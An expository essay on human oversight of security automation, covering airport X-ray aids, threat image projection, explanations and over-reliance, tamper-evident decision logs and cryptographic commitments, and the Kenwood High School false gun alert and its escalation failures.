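In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) asked 30 working, certified airport screeners and 31 students to look for guns and knives in 265 X-ray images, half of which contained a weapon. They excluded the results of one student who did very poorly. Half of each group worked without an aid. The other half could switch on an aid that gave a general warning or drew a red frame around the suspicious object. The aid was right 75% of the time. It sometimes raised false alarms or framed the wrong object, but it never marked a bag as clear when there was a weapon inside.

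The students' *d′* rose from 1.15 without the aid to 1.49 with it. The screeners' *d′* hardly changed, from 2.29 to 2.33, and Chavaillaz and colleagues conclude that the aid helped only the students. But the aid also made both groups more willing to call a bag dangerous, and such a shift can hide an improvement in *d′*. The table uses each group's averages to estimate what share of bags that group called dangerous.

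| | Weapons found | Harmless bags flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 48% | 11% |
| Students with the aid | 67% | 15% |
| Screeners alone | 76% | 6% |
| Screeners with the aid | 84% | 9% |

By this estimate, screeners with the aid found more weapons but also searched more harmless bags. With *s* at 0.5, their *d*ₐ rises from about 1.9 to 2.1, while the students' rises from 0.7 to 1.2. The screeners' gain may be due to chance, since each group had only 15 people, but the experiment doesn't show that the aid was useless to them.

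Whether an airport should want that gain depends on how rare weapons are. If one bag in 10,000 contained a weapon, the aid would lead to roughly 4,000 extra searches for each additional weapon found.

The screeners agreed with 76% of the aid's alarms and the students with 58%. When the aid reported no weapon, the screeners agreed 96% of the time and the students 88%. The screeners' higher agreement is surprising if expertise makes people sceptical of machines. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners judged the aid's reliability better and used it to confirm their own decisions. They may also have recognised more weapons themselves, and so agreed with more of the correct alarms. Three of the 15 screeners who had the aid never switched it on.

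A buyer who hopes to replace trained screeners with cheaper staff and an aid can compare the second and third rows of the table. Students with the aid still found fewer weapons than screeners without it, and flagged more than twice as many harmless bags. A real aid will sometimes miss a weapon, but this one never did, so the experiment can't show whether the screeners would have caught its misses or trusted it and let the bag through.

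### Slipping fake threats into the work

Real threats are so rare that many airports show screeners fake ones. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which images contain a fake. After she decides, the system shows her whether she found it. These seeded tests give her practice and the feedback that the job otherwise almost never provides.

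The system also records the score. Under EU rules, many airports set a minimum share of fakes that a screener must find. If she falls below it, she has to take extra training and pass a test before returning to work.

The fake threats inserted into X-ray images have to look real, or screeners learn to spot the fakes instead of real threats. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 images from a European airport. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some had technical faults, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a bomb at an odd angle among neatly packed clothes. Others showed a weapon where no attacker would put it, such as in plain view on top of a small purse.

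The problem was mostly with trays of loose items, such as jackets and keys, where screeners judged 65% of the fakes unrealistic, compared with 8% in bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues therefore recommend putting more fakes into bags, especially cluttered ones, while keeping some in trays so that screeners don't stop looking there. An airport can also prepare complete images in advance and have someone check them. This works only where the screener can't see the actual bag, because otherwise she would notice that it doesn't match the image.

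The right number of fakes depends on what they are for. Suppose a screener sees 600 bags a shift and works 20 shifts a month. One fake in every 1,000 bags gives her 12 tests a month, which is too few to judge her by. One in every 100 gives her 120, which is enough for a useful score. That probably isn't enough to stop her missing more targets because they are rare. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, people still missed more than twice the share of targets when one bag in ten contained one as when one in two did. Adding more fakes to counter this will also slow down the queue.

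Other security jobs can use the same method. A supervisor at a passport office can add pairs of lookalikes that the software has wrongly matched. One in a security operations centre can add the records of an old intrusion to the day's alerts, as long as they are marked as tests so that the system doesn't disconnect anyone's laptop in response. Tests for automation bias should contain a wrong verdict from the machine, and tests for algorithm aversion should contain a correct verdict that looks doubtful. A supervisor who tests only for automation bias will reward people for overruling the machine, whether or not it is right.

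The method may not keep camera operators alert. *CCTV: A challenging case for threat image projection implementation* describes an experiment in which 73 people watched a 90-minute video of an industrial plant. Some of them saw objects that the researchers had inserted to help them stay attentive. There were signs of a benefit, but it was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that a screener has to give an answer about every bag, while someone watching a video can watch for minutes without deciding anything. Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008), who reviewed research on searching recorded camera footage, suggest instead testing staff from time to time on footage made for the purpose.

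### How much a perfect score proves

A screener who finds all of 100 fakes may still miss some threats. If her true miss rate is *m*, the chance that she finds every one of *n* fakes is:

(1 − *m*)^*n*

With a miss rate of 3%, she would still get a perfect score on 100 tests about 5% of the time. So by the usual standard of 95% confidence, 100 tests without a miss show only that her miss rate is probably below 3%. A shortcut for finding this limit is to divide three by the number of tests.

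| Tests without a miss | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

A fake doesn't test a screener if she can tell it's fake because it looks wrong. If she recognises 34 of the 100 this way, only the other 66 count, and her miss rate could be as high as 4.5%. For the same reason, Riz à Porta and colleagues expect scores on fakes to overstate how many real threats screeners would find. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because people who do well on the fakes also tend to do well in certification tests.

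Testing each screener only a few times can also be unfair to staff. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of the fakes on average. If a manager sent anyone who scored below 80% for retraining, about one in 14 average screeners would be sent through bad luck after 25 tests each, but fewer than one in 100 would be after 100 tests each. A manager who can't run that many tests on each person can combine the results for a whole team, which will show whether the checkpoint works but not who needs help.

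A seeded test also measures only the step where someone inserts it. If a supervisor adds fake alerts to an operator's queue, she learns how well the operator reviews alerts, but not what the software misses. To find those misses, someone has to carry a test object past the camera or check a random sample of footage the software did not flag.

### Staffing and rest

Watching every camera live takes more people than most organisations can afford. *Human Factors of CCTV* (2012), a review of research for control rooms, reports that the right number of images per operator depends on how complex the task is, and that most of the literature sets the maximum at 16. At that rate, Baltimore County's schools would need almost 440 people to watch 7,000 cameras at once. An operator who divided her time equally among 16 images would look at each for less than four seconds a minute.

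The 1999 guide recommends that schools monitor live video mainly when something calls for a decision, such as a visitor ringing at a locked door, or for short periods when staff expect trouble, such as a lunch hour when thieves often break into parked cars, rather than continuously. Detection software extends this idea because it can alert an operator when it finds something on any camera. Operators then spend their time making decisions, which people do better than waiting. But they also depend on these alerts, so the school still needs to test for what the software misses.

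Where someone has to watch continuously, guards can rotate without extra staff. Three guards, for example, can take 20-minute turns at the screens, the front door and the patrol route. However, changing tasks may not help as much as a break. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, compared complete rest with interruptions in which people did another task, and concluded that rest was better. Someone who leaves the cameras to check a queue of login alerts is still using up her attention.

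Real rest costs more because it requires more staff. If each operator watches for 20 minutes and then rests for ten, a screen needs one and a half people on duty instead of one. Round-the-clock cover already takes 4.2 employees per position, so this raises the number to 6.3. Before paying for two more salaries per screen, a manager can compare her own team's seeded-test scores from the first 20 minutes of a watch with those from later on. If the later scores are no worse, as Donald and colleagues found with specialists, she can let people watch for longer.

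### Practice without the machine

Skills fade when people stop using them, and rest doesn't restore them. Bainbridge described how operators who only monitor a process become clumsy at running it. The same could happen to a screener who waits for a red frame before she looks closely at a bag.

Chavaillaz and colleagues note that European rules require airport X-ray screeners to do at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. They also cite a study of 5,717 screeners over four years, in which people improved quickly during roughly their first 50 hours of computer-based training and more slowly after that. At an hour a month, a new screener would take over four years to reach 50 hours, so employers should provide most of the training at the start and use the monthly hour to maintain skills.

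Hillstrom and colleagues advise teaching new staff to recognise targets in simple scenes first, and then in harder ones. In their view, staff should practise staying vigilant only after that, with exercises in which they can miss a target and find out that they did.

Staff can also practise during normal work without making the site less safe. For part of each shift, the software can hide its result until the operator has given her own answer, as in one of the face-matching experiments. She practises using her own judgement, and the software still catches some of what she misses. Her first answers also give her manager a record of how well she works unaided. A manager who starts this record before the software is introduced can see whether the operator's skill is fading and retrain her before the software fails.

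## Designing the system so that its decisions can be seen

A manager can compare an operator's own answers with the software's only if the system is designed to save both. If a door controller records a refusal but not the score behind it, nobody can later work out whether a different threshold would have let the person in. Adding scores to the log afterwards helps only with future refusals.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) argues that outsiders can never be certain that a program has a particular property unless its designers built it to guarantee that property. Reading the code isn't enough. Heartbleed, a flaw that put most internet users at risk, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. Testing isn't enough either, because nobody can try every possible input.

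Most buyers don't need certainty, though. An outside laboratory can estimate a face recognition system's error rates without seeing its code, even if nobody designed the system for inspection. But the laboratory can't recover the history of individual decisions, such as what the camera captured on a given morning, which version of the software was running, and who overrode the system. The system has to be designed from the start to record that history.

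Visibility is also a point in favour of automation. A post on the LSE blog argues that a computer's decisions can be much easier to review than those of a team of officials. A guard may not remember by the afternoon why he turned someone away in the morning, and he may not have known his real reason at the time.

### One refusal, three records

*Transparent to whom* (2018) argues that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience. A security system has at least three such audiences: the operator, the person it affects and the auditor. In the invented example below, a system at a staff entrance compares each employee's face with their badge photo, and one Monday it refuses to let someone in.

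| Audience | Record |
|---|---|
| Operator | Door 4 refused badge 1187 at 07:42. The badge is valid, but the face scored 0.66 and the threshold is 0.70. At this door, 19 in 20 people refused turn out to own the badge. The badge photo is six years old. Since 07:42: two more refusals at door 4, and low sun on the camera. |
| Employee | An automated system refused you entry at 07:42 because your face did not match your badge photo closely enough. No member of staff took part in this decision. Press the button to speak to reception, or quote reference 4-0311 to have someone check it. |
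| Auditor | Event 4-0311, software version 3.2, score 0.66. The security manager set the threshold to 0.70 on 2 March. Operator 12 checked the employee's identity and opened the door at 07:45. This month: 20,000 attempts and 200 refusals, of which operators overrode 190 after checking identity. In 50 tests with borrowed badges, the door admitted one person. |

The operator can't do much with a score of 0.66 by itself, so her record shows how often such refusals are wrong. It also shows what has changed since the alert. Three refusals while the sun is low suggest a problem with the camera, which she could not have known from the first refusal alone. She still has to check each person's identity, because even if nineteen out of twenty refusals are wrong, the twentieth person may have stolen the badge.

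The employee needs to know that a machine made the decision, the reason for it, and what she can do next. Her notice leaves out the score because an impostor who scored 0.66 without glasses and 0.68 with them would know that the glasses were helping. The employer can give her the score once she has proved who she is.

In the auditor's figures, operators reversed 95% of the refusals, but those reversals were less than 1% of all attempts. A high override rate could mean that the software is too strict or that operators let people through without checking properly. The borrowed badges test only the software, so the auditor would need a similar test of the operators to distinguish between these explanations.

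### Showing some of the workings

Edwards and colleagues draw on two ideas to show people some of how a system works. "Seamful design" makes the limits of a system and the joins between its parts into visible features. In "system accounts", a system presents its current state and its reasons in terms people can follow.

They also suggest a better version of the firewall messages that most people couldn't answer. The question would appear inside the user's music player and explain that she is connecting to a music store the program hasn't connected to before. She may know whether the store is legitimate, even if she can't interpret a numerical address. A staff entrance could similarly show each person the picture its camera is using, so that an employee who sees her face in shadow can step forward and try again.

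Beggs and Tucker (2022), in *The dynamics of belief*, propose a display for autonomous systems. A line runs from "monitoring" at the top to "intervening" at the bottom, and a point moves down it as evidence builds. Marks on the line show where the system will issue a warning and where it will act. The point's position is based on the same values the system uses to decide, so a person watching can see how close it is to acting. A language model that writes a plausible reason afterward doesn't offer this, because that reason may not be what caused the decision.

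They apply the idea to an offender whose sentence limits his drinking and his movements. The system turns his blood alcohol and his distance from home into two numbers between 0 and 1. Values up to a quarter are acceptable, and values of three-quarters or more are a problem. The range in between allows for faulty devices and gives the system time to warn him, so that he can stop drinking or go home before anyone intervenes. The proposal is theoretical, so it doesn't show whether probation staff would read such a display correctly.

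### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation can increase an overseer's trust in an AI without making her judgments more accurate. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. The explanations did not improve accuracy beyond showing people only the AI's answer and its confidence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a possible reason from another study, in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of judging its content.

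Explanations seem to work better when they give the overseer something to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the AI's answer is easier than doing the task unaided. A red frame around an object in a bag makes verification easier in this way, but a written summary of a week of logins doesn't. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions together with an AI, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

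Specific evidence can also make people less likely to accept a correct answer. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested software that lists the features it has detected and then bases its verdict on them. In a bird identification task, each additional wrong feature cut the odds that people followed a correct verdict by 28% with one version of the software, but made almost no difference with the other. The analysis was exploratory and no image had more than two wrong features, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The participants' doubt was reasonable, since a wrong feature shows that the software has made at least one mistake.

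An explanation can also warn people that a recommendation may be biased. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with both AI recommendations and information about how biased those recommendations were. The bias information made their decisions fairer. The researchers generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment tested how people respond to such warnings but not whether real software could produce accurate ones.

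Even experts miss many of an AI's errors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted mistakes in an AI's ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of them and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the mistakes when the AI was wrong by four points, but only 29% when it was wrong by two. They rarely changed their own ratings in response to the AI, and whether it was right made little difference: they revised 21% of their ratings where it was wrong and 17% where it was right.

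People may be easier to mislead when they see an answer before giving their own. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), when the AI's confidence was low, participants adopted 77% of its correct suggestions and 61% of its incorrect ones. They did not over-rely on the AI in this way when they answered smaller parts of the question without seeing its answers. A security analyst could decide whether a login came from a familiar laptop, and whether the employee was travelling, before seeing the software's conclusion about the account.

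*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that trust and understanding are different, and a mistaken explanation can do lasting harm. It cites an experiment in which people classified architectural styles with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations made them worse at the task, and they remained worse when they later worked alone. An operator who learns her job from a system's explanations could pick up its mistakes in the same way.

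A buyer should judge explanations by how they affect operators' judgements, rather than by whether operators say they like them. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study of security alerts, counted how often people changed their first judgement after reading an explanation. A buyer can run the same test on old alerts with known outcomes, as long as she counts changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong.

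### Does disclosure help attackers?

Cryptographers have long held that a system should be safe even when outsiders know how it works, although security managers often object that this knowledge makes it easier to defeat. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures the system, so only the key has to be secret. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, extended this to computer security as the principle of "open design". If a system's safety doesn't depend on attackers' ignorance, many reviewers can look for flaws, and a sceptical user can check that it is good enough. They also thought it unrealistic to keep the design of a widely distributed system secret. Anyone determined to study a detector that thousands of schools use can probably get hold of one.

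Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that not everyone agreed that a system's design should not be secret, especially people used to military security. A secret design can make an attack harder and, above all, make the attacker more likely to be caught while working out how the system behaves.

That objection is stronger for detectors than for ciphers. The owner of a cipher can replace a leaked key in seconds with one that works as well, but changing a detector's threshold makes it either miss more threats or raise more false alarms.

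Suppose a detector catches 95% of attempts to hide a weapon. Someone who tries once at a school entrance will probably be caught. But if he has a copy of the detector at home and knows the threshold, he can test methods there until one works, then use only that one at the school. If each method has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

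A detector's threshold is useful to an attacker only if he also has the detector. The Met publishes the threshold of its live face recognition system, but a wanted man can't calculate his own score without the software and the police's photograph of him. So an operator should worry less about publishing the threshold than about who can get a copy of the software, how many attempts a stranger can make at a door, and whether the door reveals scores.

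The names on a watchlist must stay secret because a man who learns he is on it can avoid the cameras. The police can't replace a leaked name with another, as they could a cryptographic key. But they can publish the length of the list and the rules for adding people to it without revealing who is on it.

The signs that a system looks for fall somewhere in between. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a tax authority whose signs of fraud lose their value once cheats know them. They add that people are less likely to manipulate signs that are hard to change. A burglar who learns that a camera system looks for loitering can keep walking, but someone bringing a gun into a school can't easily avoid carrying metal.

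Most operators could publish error rates, thresholds, override counts and the rules for watchlists, and show the names on those lists and the software only to an auditor. Buyers need to know more than the public does. A school, for example, needs a map of its blind spots to fix them, but publishing that map could help an attacker.

### Committing to a secret rule

Kroll and colleagues describe how an operator can keep a rule secret and still prove that it existed on a certain date and that the system applied it. The operator uses a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. The commitment relies on a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint.

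Suppose an airport has a secret rule for choosing which passengers to search.

1. The airport saves the rule in a file and generates a long random number, which serves as the key to the envelope.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the two together, commitment = *H*(key, rule), and publishes it in a newspaper.
3. It uses the rule for a year without revealing it.
4. A passenger complains, and a court orders the airport to hand over the rule and the key. The court computes the fingerprint again. If it matches the one in the newspaper, the airport has produced the rule it committed to.

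The random number prevents people from guessing the threshold. Without it, anyone could compute the fingerprints of all 101 two-decimal values from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matched.

The newspaper proves that the rule existed, but not that the airport used it. To prove that it did, the airport also commits to the information about each passenger and to each decision. It then publishes a *zero-knowledge proof* that applying the committed rule to the committed information gives the committed decision. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so anyone can check it without seeing the rule or the passenger's details.

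*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies these tools to court-approved surveillance, where a suspect who learns of an order could sabotage the investigation. Judges, police and companies publish commitments to what they have done, prove that their actions are consistent, and jointly compute statistics about surveillance without disclosing individual cases.

Random searches need similar protection. Kroll and colleagues cite evidence that random procedures keep guards more alert, and smugglers can't prepare for searches they can't predict. But a guard who searches a passenger because of race can claim the choice was random. To rule this out, the airport can commit to a secret number before the shift, then select passengers by combining it with a random number from an outside body and each passenger's ticket number. Afterwards the airport reveals its number, and an auditor can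 check that the guards searched the people the calculation selected.

These methods don't make a rule fair. An airport could commit in advance to a discriminatory rule and prove that it applied it. It could also refuse to reveal the rule it committed to. A court would then know that something was wrong but not what, though it could assume the worst. A system that learns from each decision needs a new commitment every time it changes.

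Kroll and colleagues accept that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. For a single office door, it is probably enough to commit to the software and settings and let an auditor inspect them confidentially. This would catch a problem they describe with American voting machines, some of which ran updated software that nobody had certified.

### A log that exposes tampering

A *decision log* is a lasting record of what information a system received, what it decided and did, and how people responded. The log is usually just a file. Kroll and colleagues note that intruders often rewrite logs to hide what they did. An employee with the right password can do the same. Saltzer and Schroeder compare a good record of tampering to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can still get in, but only by damaging the cabinet, which its owner will notice. They warn that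 on a computer, a clever attacker can repair the damage.

A *hash-chained log* makes the damage much harder to repair, because each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Real fingerprints are much longer than the invented ones in this example.

| Entry | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 07:40, badge 2210, admitted | 0000 | 7c1e |
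| 2. 07:42, badge 1187, refused | 7c1e | b25a |
| 3. 07:44, badge 3041, admitted | b25a | 90d3 |

At 08:00 the system sends the latest fingerprint, 90d3, to an outside auditor. That afternoon, a manager who wants to hide the refusal changes entry 2 to "admitted".

1. The fingerprint of the altered entry is now e81f instead of b25a.
2. Entry 3 still contains b25a, so anyone who recalculates the chain finds a mismatch.
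3. To hide the mismatch, the manager recalculates entry 3 as well, and its fingerprint becomes 4a67.
4. The chain is now consistent, but it ends in 4a67, and the auditor holds 90d3.

The manager can't change what the auditor already has, so the auditor knows that someone altered the log before that point. Deleting entry 2 or inserting a new entry before entry 3 would have the same effect.

If the manager had changed the entry at 07:50, before the system sent anything to the auditor, he could have recalculated the whole chain without leaving a trace. A system that sends a fingerprint every minute leaves him much less time to do this than one that sends it every night. The auditor also has to be independent, because a colleague who keeps the fingerprints on the same network could replace them.

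The mismatch doesn't show who changed the log or what it used to contain, so the operator needs a separate copy to restore it. A chain also can't detect an entry that was false when the system wrote it. If the camera's clock is wrong, or an operator types "identity checked" without checking, the chain preserves the mistake. It can't show an event that was never logged either, such as an employee entering through a propped-open door. An auditor has to compare the log with something else, such as camera footage or her own test visit, to find false or missing entries.

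### When seeing isn't enough

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford dispute the idea that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and control it. They list ten limits of transparency, several of which apply directly to security systems.

Full access does not guarantee understanding. When Google's photo software labelled black people as gorillas, its engineers could inspect the whole system but could not say exactly where the problem arose. Too much information can also hide things, sometimes deliberately, as when an organisation answers a request for records by printing all of them. A security company that gives an auditor ten million raw log entries has technically disclosed everything, but the auditor may still be unable to find the system's decisions among them.

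Disclosure may also leave people with no more power than before. Ananny and Crawford observe that exposing bad practice works only if the people responsible are vulnerable to exposure and somebody can act on what is revealed. An employee who can't get through a camera-controlled door every winter morning may know exactly why and still depend on her employer to fix the camera. Relying on transparency also leaves individuals to find and interpret information, which they may not have the time or training to do.

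They recommend examining the whole system, including the people, rules and institutions around the software. For a staff entrance, that would include who chose the threshold, whether operators feel free to override it, and whether anyone reads the complaints.

Records are still useful despite their argument. Anyone can use the Met's deployment log to calculate what share of its software's alerts officers confirmed as false, even though the log contains nothing about how the software compares faces. Outsiders can use that figure to challenge both the police and their critics, but the police still control the watchlist.

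### What detailed logs cost the people in them

A log that lets people check a system's decisions also tracks everyone who uses the system. If 300 employees each go through ten doors a day and the system logs every decision to admit or refuse them, the company collects 750,000 entries in a year of 250 working days. These entries show who arrives late, who visits the nurse and who has lunch with the union representative. If 1% are refusals, the other 742,500 record people being let in.

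Beggs and Tucker's offender monitor deliberately leaves out whatever the court's restrictions don't require. It doesn't record whether the offender is reading or asleep, even if a sensor could detect it. A company could similarly keep the details of refusals for as long as people can challenge them, and reduce admissions to daily totals after a month. But an admission may also turn out to be a mistake. If the company discovers in June that someone used a stolen badge in March, the records that would have shown where he went are gone.

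A hash chain treats every missing entry as tampering, so a designer can keep personal details that will later be deleted in a separate file. The chain holds only a commitment to them, which is a fingerprint made with a random key. When the details are due for deletion, the company deletes both them and the key. The chain still passes verification, and nobody can use the remaining fingerprint to test a guess about who came in. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a more elaborate system, in which the public can audit secret records, nobody can back-date an entry, and the record-keeper can account for deletions.

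Logs also affect the people whose job is to exercise judgement. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts who must justify themselves to outsiders may invent reasons. Worse, they may start acting only on reasons that outsiders will accept, and lose the benefit of their expertise. For example, a guard may want to admit a colleague without her badge because he has known her for six years. If the override form has no box for that reason, he can either falsely tick "identity document checked" or refuse to let her in.

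Abolishing the form would be a poor solution, because it would also restrain a guard who turns people away because he dislikes the look of them. A better form would list "I know this person" as a reason. An auditor could then check whether guards who often use that reason let the wrong people in, and whether they use it for cleaners as readily as for managers.

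## Controlling what happens after an alert

Escalation is the step from an alert to a consequence, such as a locked door, a blocked account or a police dispatch. Reviewing an alert correctly does not help if the consequence follows anyway. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewers recognised a false alarm within two minutes and cancelled it, but armed police still arrived 17 minutes later.

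### The Kenwood High School alert

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside the school with friends for a ride home after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged an object in his hand as a possible gun, and the company's staff forwarded the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of the events that followed.

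| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a school-safety liaison from the county police review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. School hours are over, so the officer calls the local precinct. |
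| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

Nobody acted in the Omnilert system after 7:06. The principal and the resource officer passed the alert on outside it, where the cancellation had no effect. As a result, police confronted Allen, who had been holding a bag of crisps. He said in WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* that about eight police cars pulled up and officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him.

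Maryland's inspector general for education reported on the incident in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector general found that someone using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could overlook the cancellation, which came as a separate text. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to contact safety staff and then hearing from police that officers had cleared the school grounds.

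District staff told investigators that principals had received in-person training before the system went live. The inspector general couldn't verify this, because the district provided no attendance logs.

The district's timeline shows that three people checked the picture before anyone sent police, after Omnilert's own staff had let the alert through. The three made the correct decision, but the principal missed it. Another reviewer would probably have made the same decision, and the principal could have missed that one too. A week after the incident, and a day before the timeline came out, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that people should have made such a check (Stanley (2025), in *Gun-Toting Police Swarm, Handcuff Young Black Man*). His broader argument holds up better. He blames the software's mistake less than the people and institutions that put the software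 in a position to set off an armed response.

### The bias complaint and the lawsuit

The inspector general also investigated complaints that the software targeted students of colour, and found no bias. The Baltimore Banner reports that the software analyses moving objects and doesn't factor in race or gender. It could still be biased if its designers trained it on too few pictures of dark hands in poor light. As with the Met's alerts, the district would have to compare the race of wrongly flagged students with that of everyone who passes the cameras to settle this.

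Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that racial bias played a part. He also asks whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white. No test of the software could settle that question, because it concerns the principal's judgement.

On 17 November 2026, Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, describes their case in *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) and on a web page, *Omnilert*. The students allege that officers handcuffed and searched all four of them. They also allege that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and that the resource officer forwarded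 it to the county police. According to the complaint, as reported by Simpson (2026) in *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, one officer said "It's the Omnilert" after the searches found no weapons, and another thanked the students for not running away, because running "would have been a real problem".

*Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district says that it had a protocol and that staff needed reminding to follow it. Both could be partly right, because a written protocol does little if the software doesn't enforce it and nobody can show who learned it. No court has ruled on the allegations. The students want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using such systems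 until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

### Who may act and who is only informed

Under the district's protocol, only trained staff in its school safety department may validate or cancel an alert, and they notify the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes".

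Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. If the three reviewers were among them, the other twelve received an alarming picture and had no decision to make about it. Each of the twelve might also miss the cancellation and act on the alert. Over 1,000 cancelled alerts, that creates 12,000 chances for a mistake. Even if only one in 10,000 leads to a mistake, police will respond to about one cancelled alert. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts.

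Shortening the list is risky because, if the gun is real, the principal is probably the person best placed to get students indoors, and even a minute's delay could matter. Reviewers can also cancel an alert by mistake, so it would be dangerous to forbid a principal to call the police after a cancellation.

The district now tells administrators with concerns to contact its head of school safety or head of schools directly. The Lawyers' Committee would require designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. Either rule depends on someone answering the phone, and the Kenwood principal had tried to contact safety staff. A district that runs its detector at night needs a reviewer on duty then. It also needs a rule for when nobody answers, such as calling the police after 30 seconds and telling them the alert's status is unknown.

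### Getting the cancellation to everyone

An alert and its cancellation should appear in the same place instead of in two separate messages. If the alert links to a page that updates itself, the reviewer's decision can replace the picture for anyone viewing it. A principal who had zoomed in on a hand at 7:05 would then have seen the picture replaced at 7:06 by a notice that safety staff had found no gun. The inspector general recommended a step in this direction, having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format.

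A designer could also wait until the reviewers have decided before messaging people who only need to be informed. At Kenwood this would have delayed those messages by two minutes and prevented the incident. During a real attack, however, the same delay would leave the principal uninformed. A self-updating page seems better where reviewers sometimes take that long, while a short hold makes sense if they nearly always decide within seconds.

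Neither method can update a screenshot. Once an image has left the system, anyone who might act on it has to be told of the cancellation another way. WMAR-2 News reports that the inspector general found the district loses control over alert notifications once police become involved. The Lawyers' Committee proposes that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system, and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. At Kenwood, a dispatcher with access to that record could have seen that the alert had been cancelled at least 11 minutes before the resource officer called.

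Lawmakers have paid more attention to making reports faster. MCSS (2025), an interim report from the Maryland Center for School Safety, describes a two-year study of ways to detect deadly weapons in public middle and high schools and report them quickly to police. Faster reporting leaves less time to withdraw a false report, so the study would be a good place to set requirements for canceling reports.

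Even complete attendance logs aren't enough to judge training. A better test is a drill in which the district issues a fake alert, cancels it a minute later and, five minutes after that, counts how many recipients can correctly state its status. This is a seeded test of the escalation rather than the detector. The district should warn the police dispatcher beforehand, in case a recipient misses the cancellation and calls the police.

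### What police should receive, and when

A camera picture may help an officer recognise a harmless object that software and reviewers misidentified. But the picture comes with other information, and according to the lawsuit, the Kenwood alert gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, a label changed how much resemblance people required before calling two faces a match. A label that reads "gun, 90%" could similarly change how much evidence people require before deciding they see a gun.

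The score is also easy to misread. Fewer than 1% of the alerts the district received needed police, so it is unlikely that nine in ten alerts marked 90% involve a gun, unless those alerts are far more reliable than the rest. A more useful figure would be the share of past alerts with the same score that turned out to be real.

The first officer at Kenwood was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", but the original alert had only flagged an object as a possible weapon. The report that police receive should therefore say that software raised the alert, what reviewers decided, and when. The Lawyers' Committee recommends telling responding officers when a call began with an AI alert. Officers would still have to prepare for a gun, but they would also know that the person might be holding something harmless, such as a snack.

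After-hours procedures need separate attention. During the school day, a resource officer may be able to look out of a window before calling anyone, but at 7:17 p.m. the Kenwood officer called the precinct. People were still on the school grounds, and according to the complaint, the students' coach had handed out the crisps himself. One call to an adult running that evening's activities might have settled the matter. The district says the county police have since reminded resource officers of the after-hours procedures. Those procedures should include a list of phone numbers for the adults running each evening's activities.

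### Locks that open and locks that stay shut

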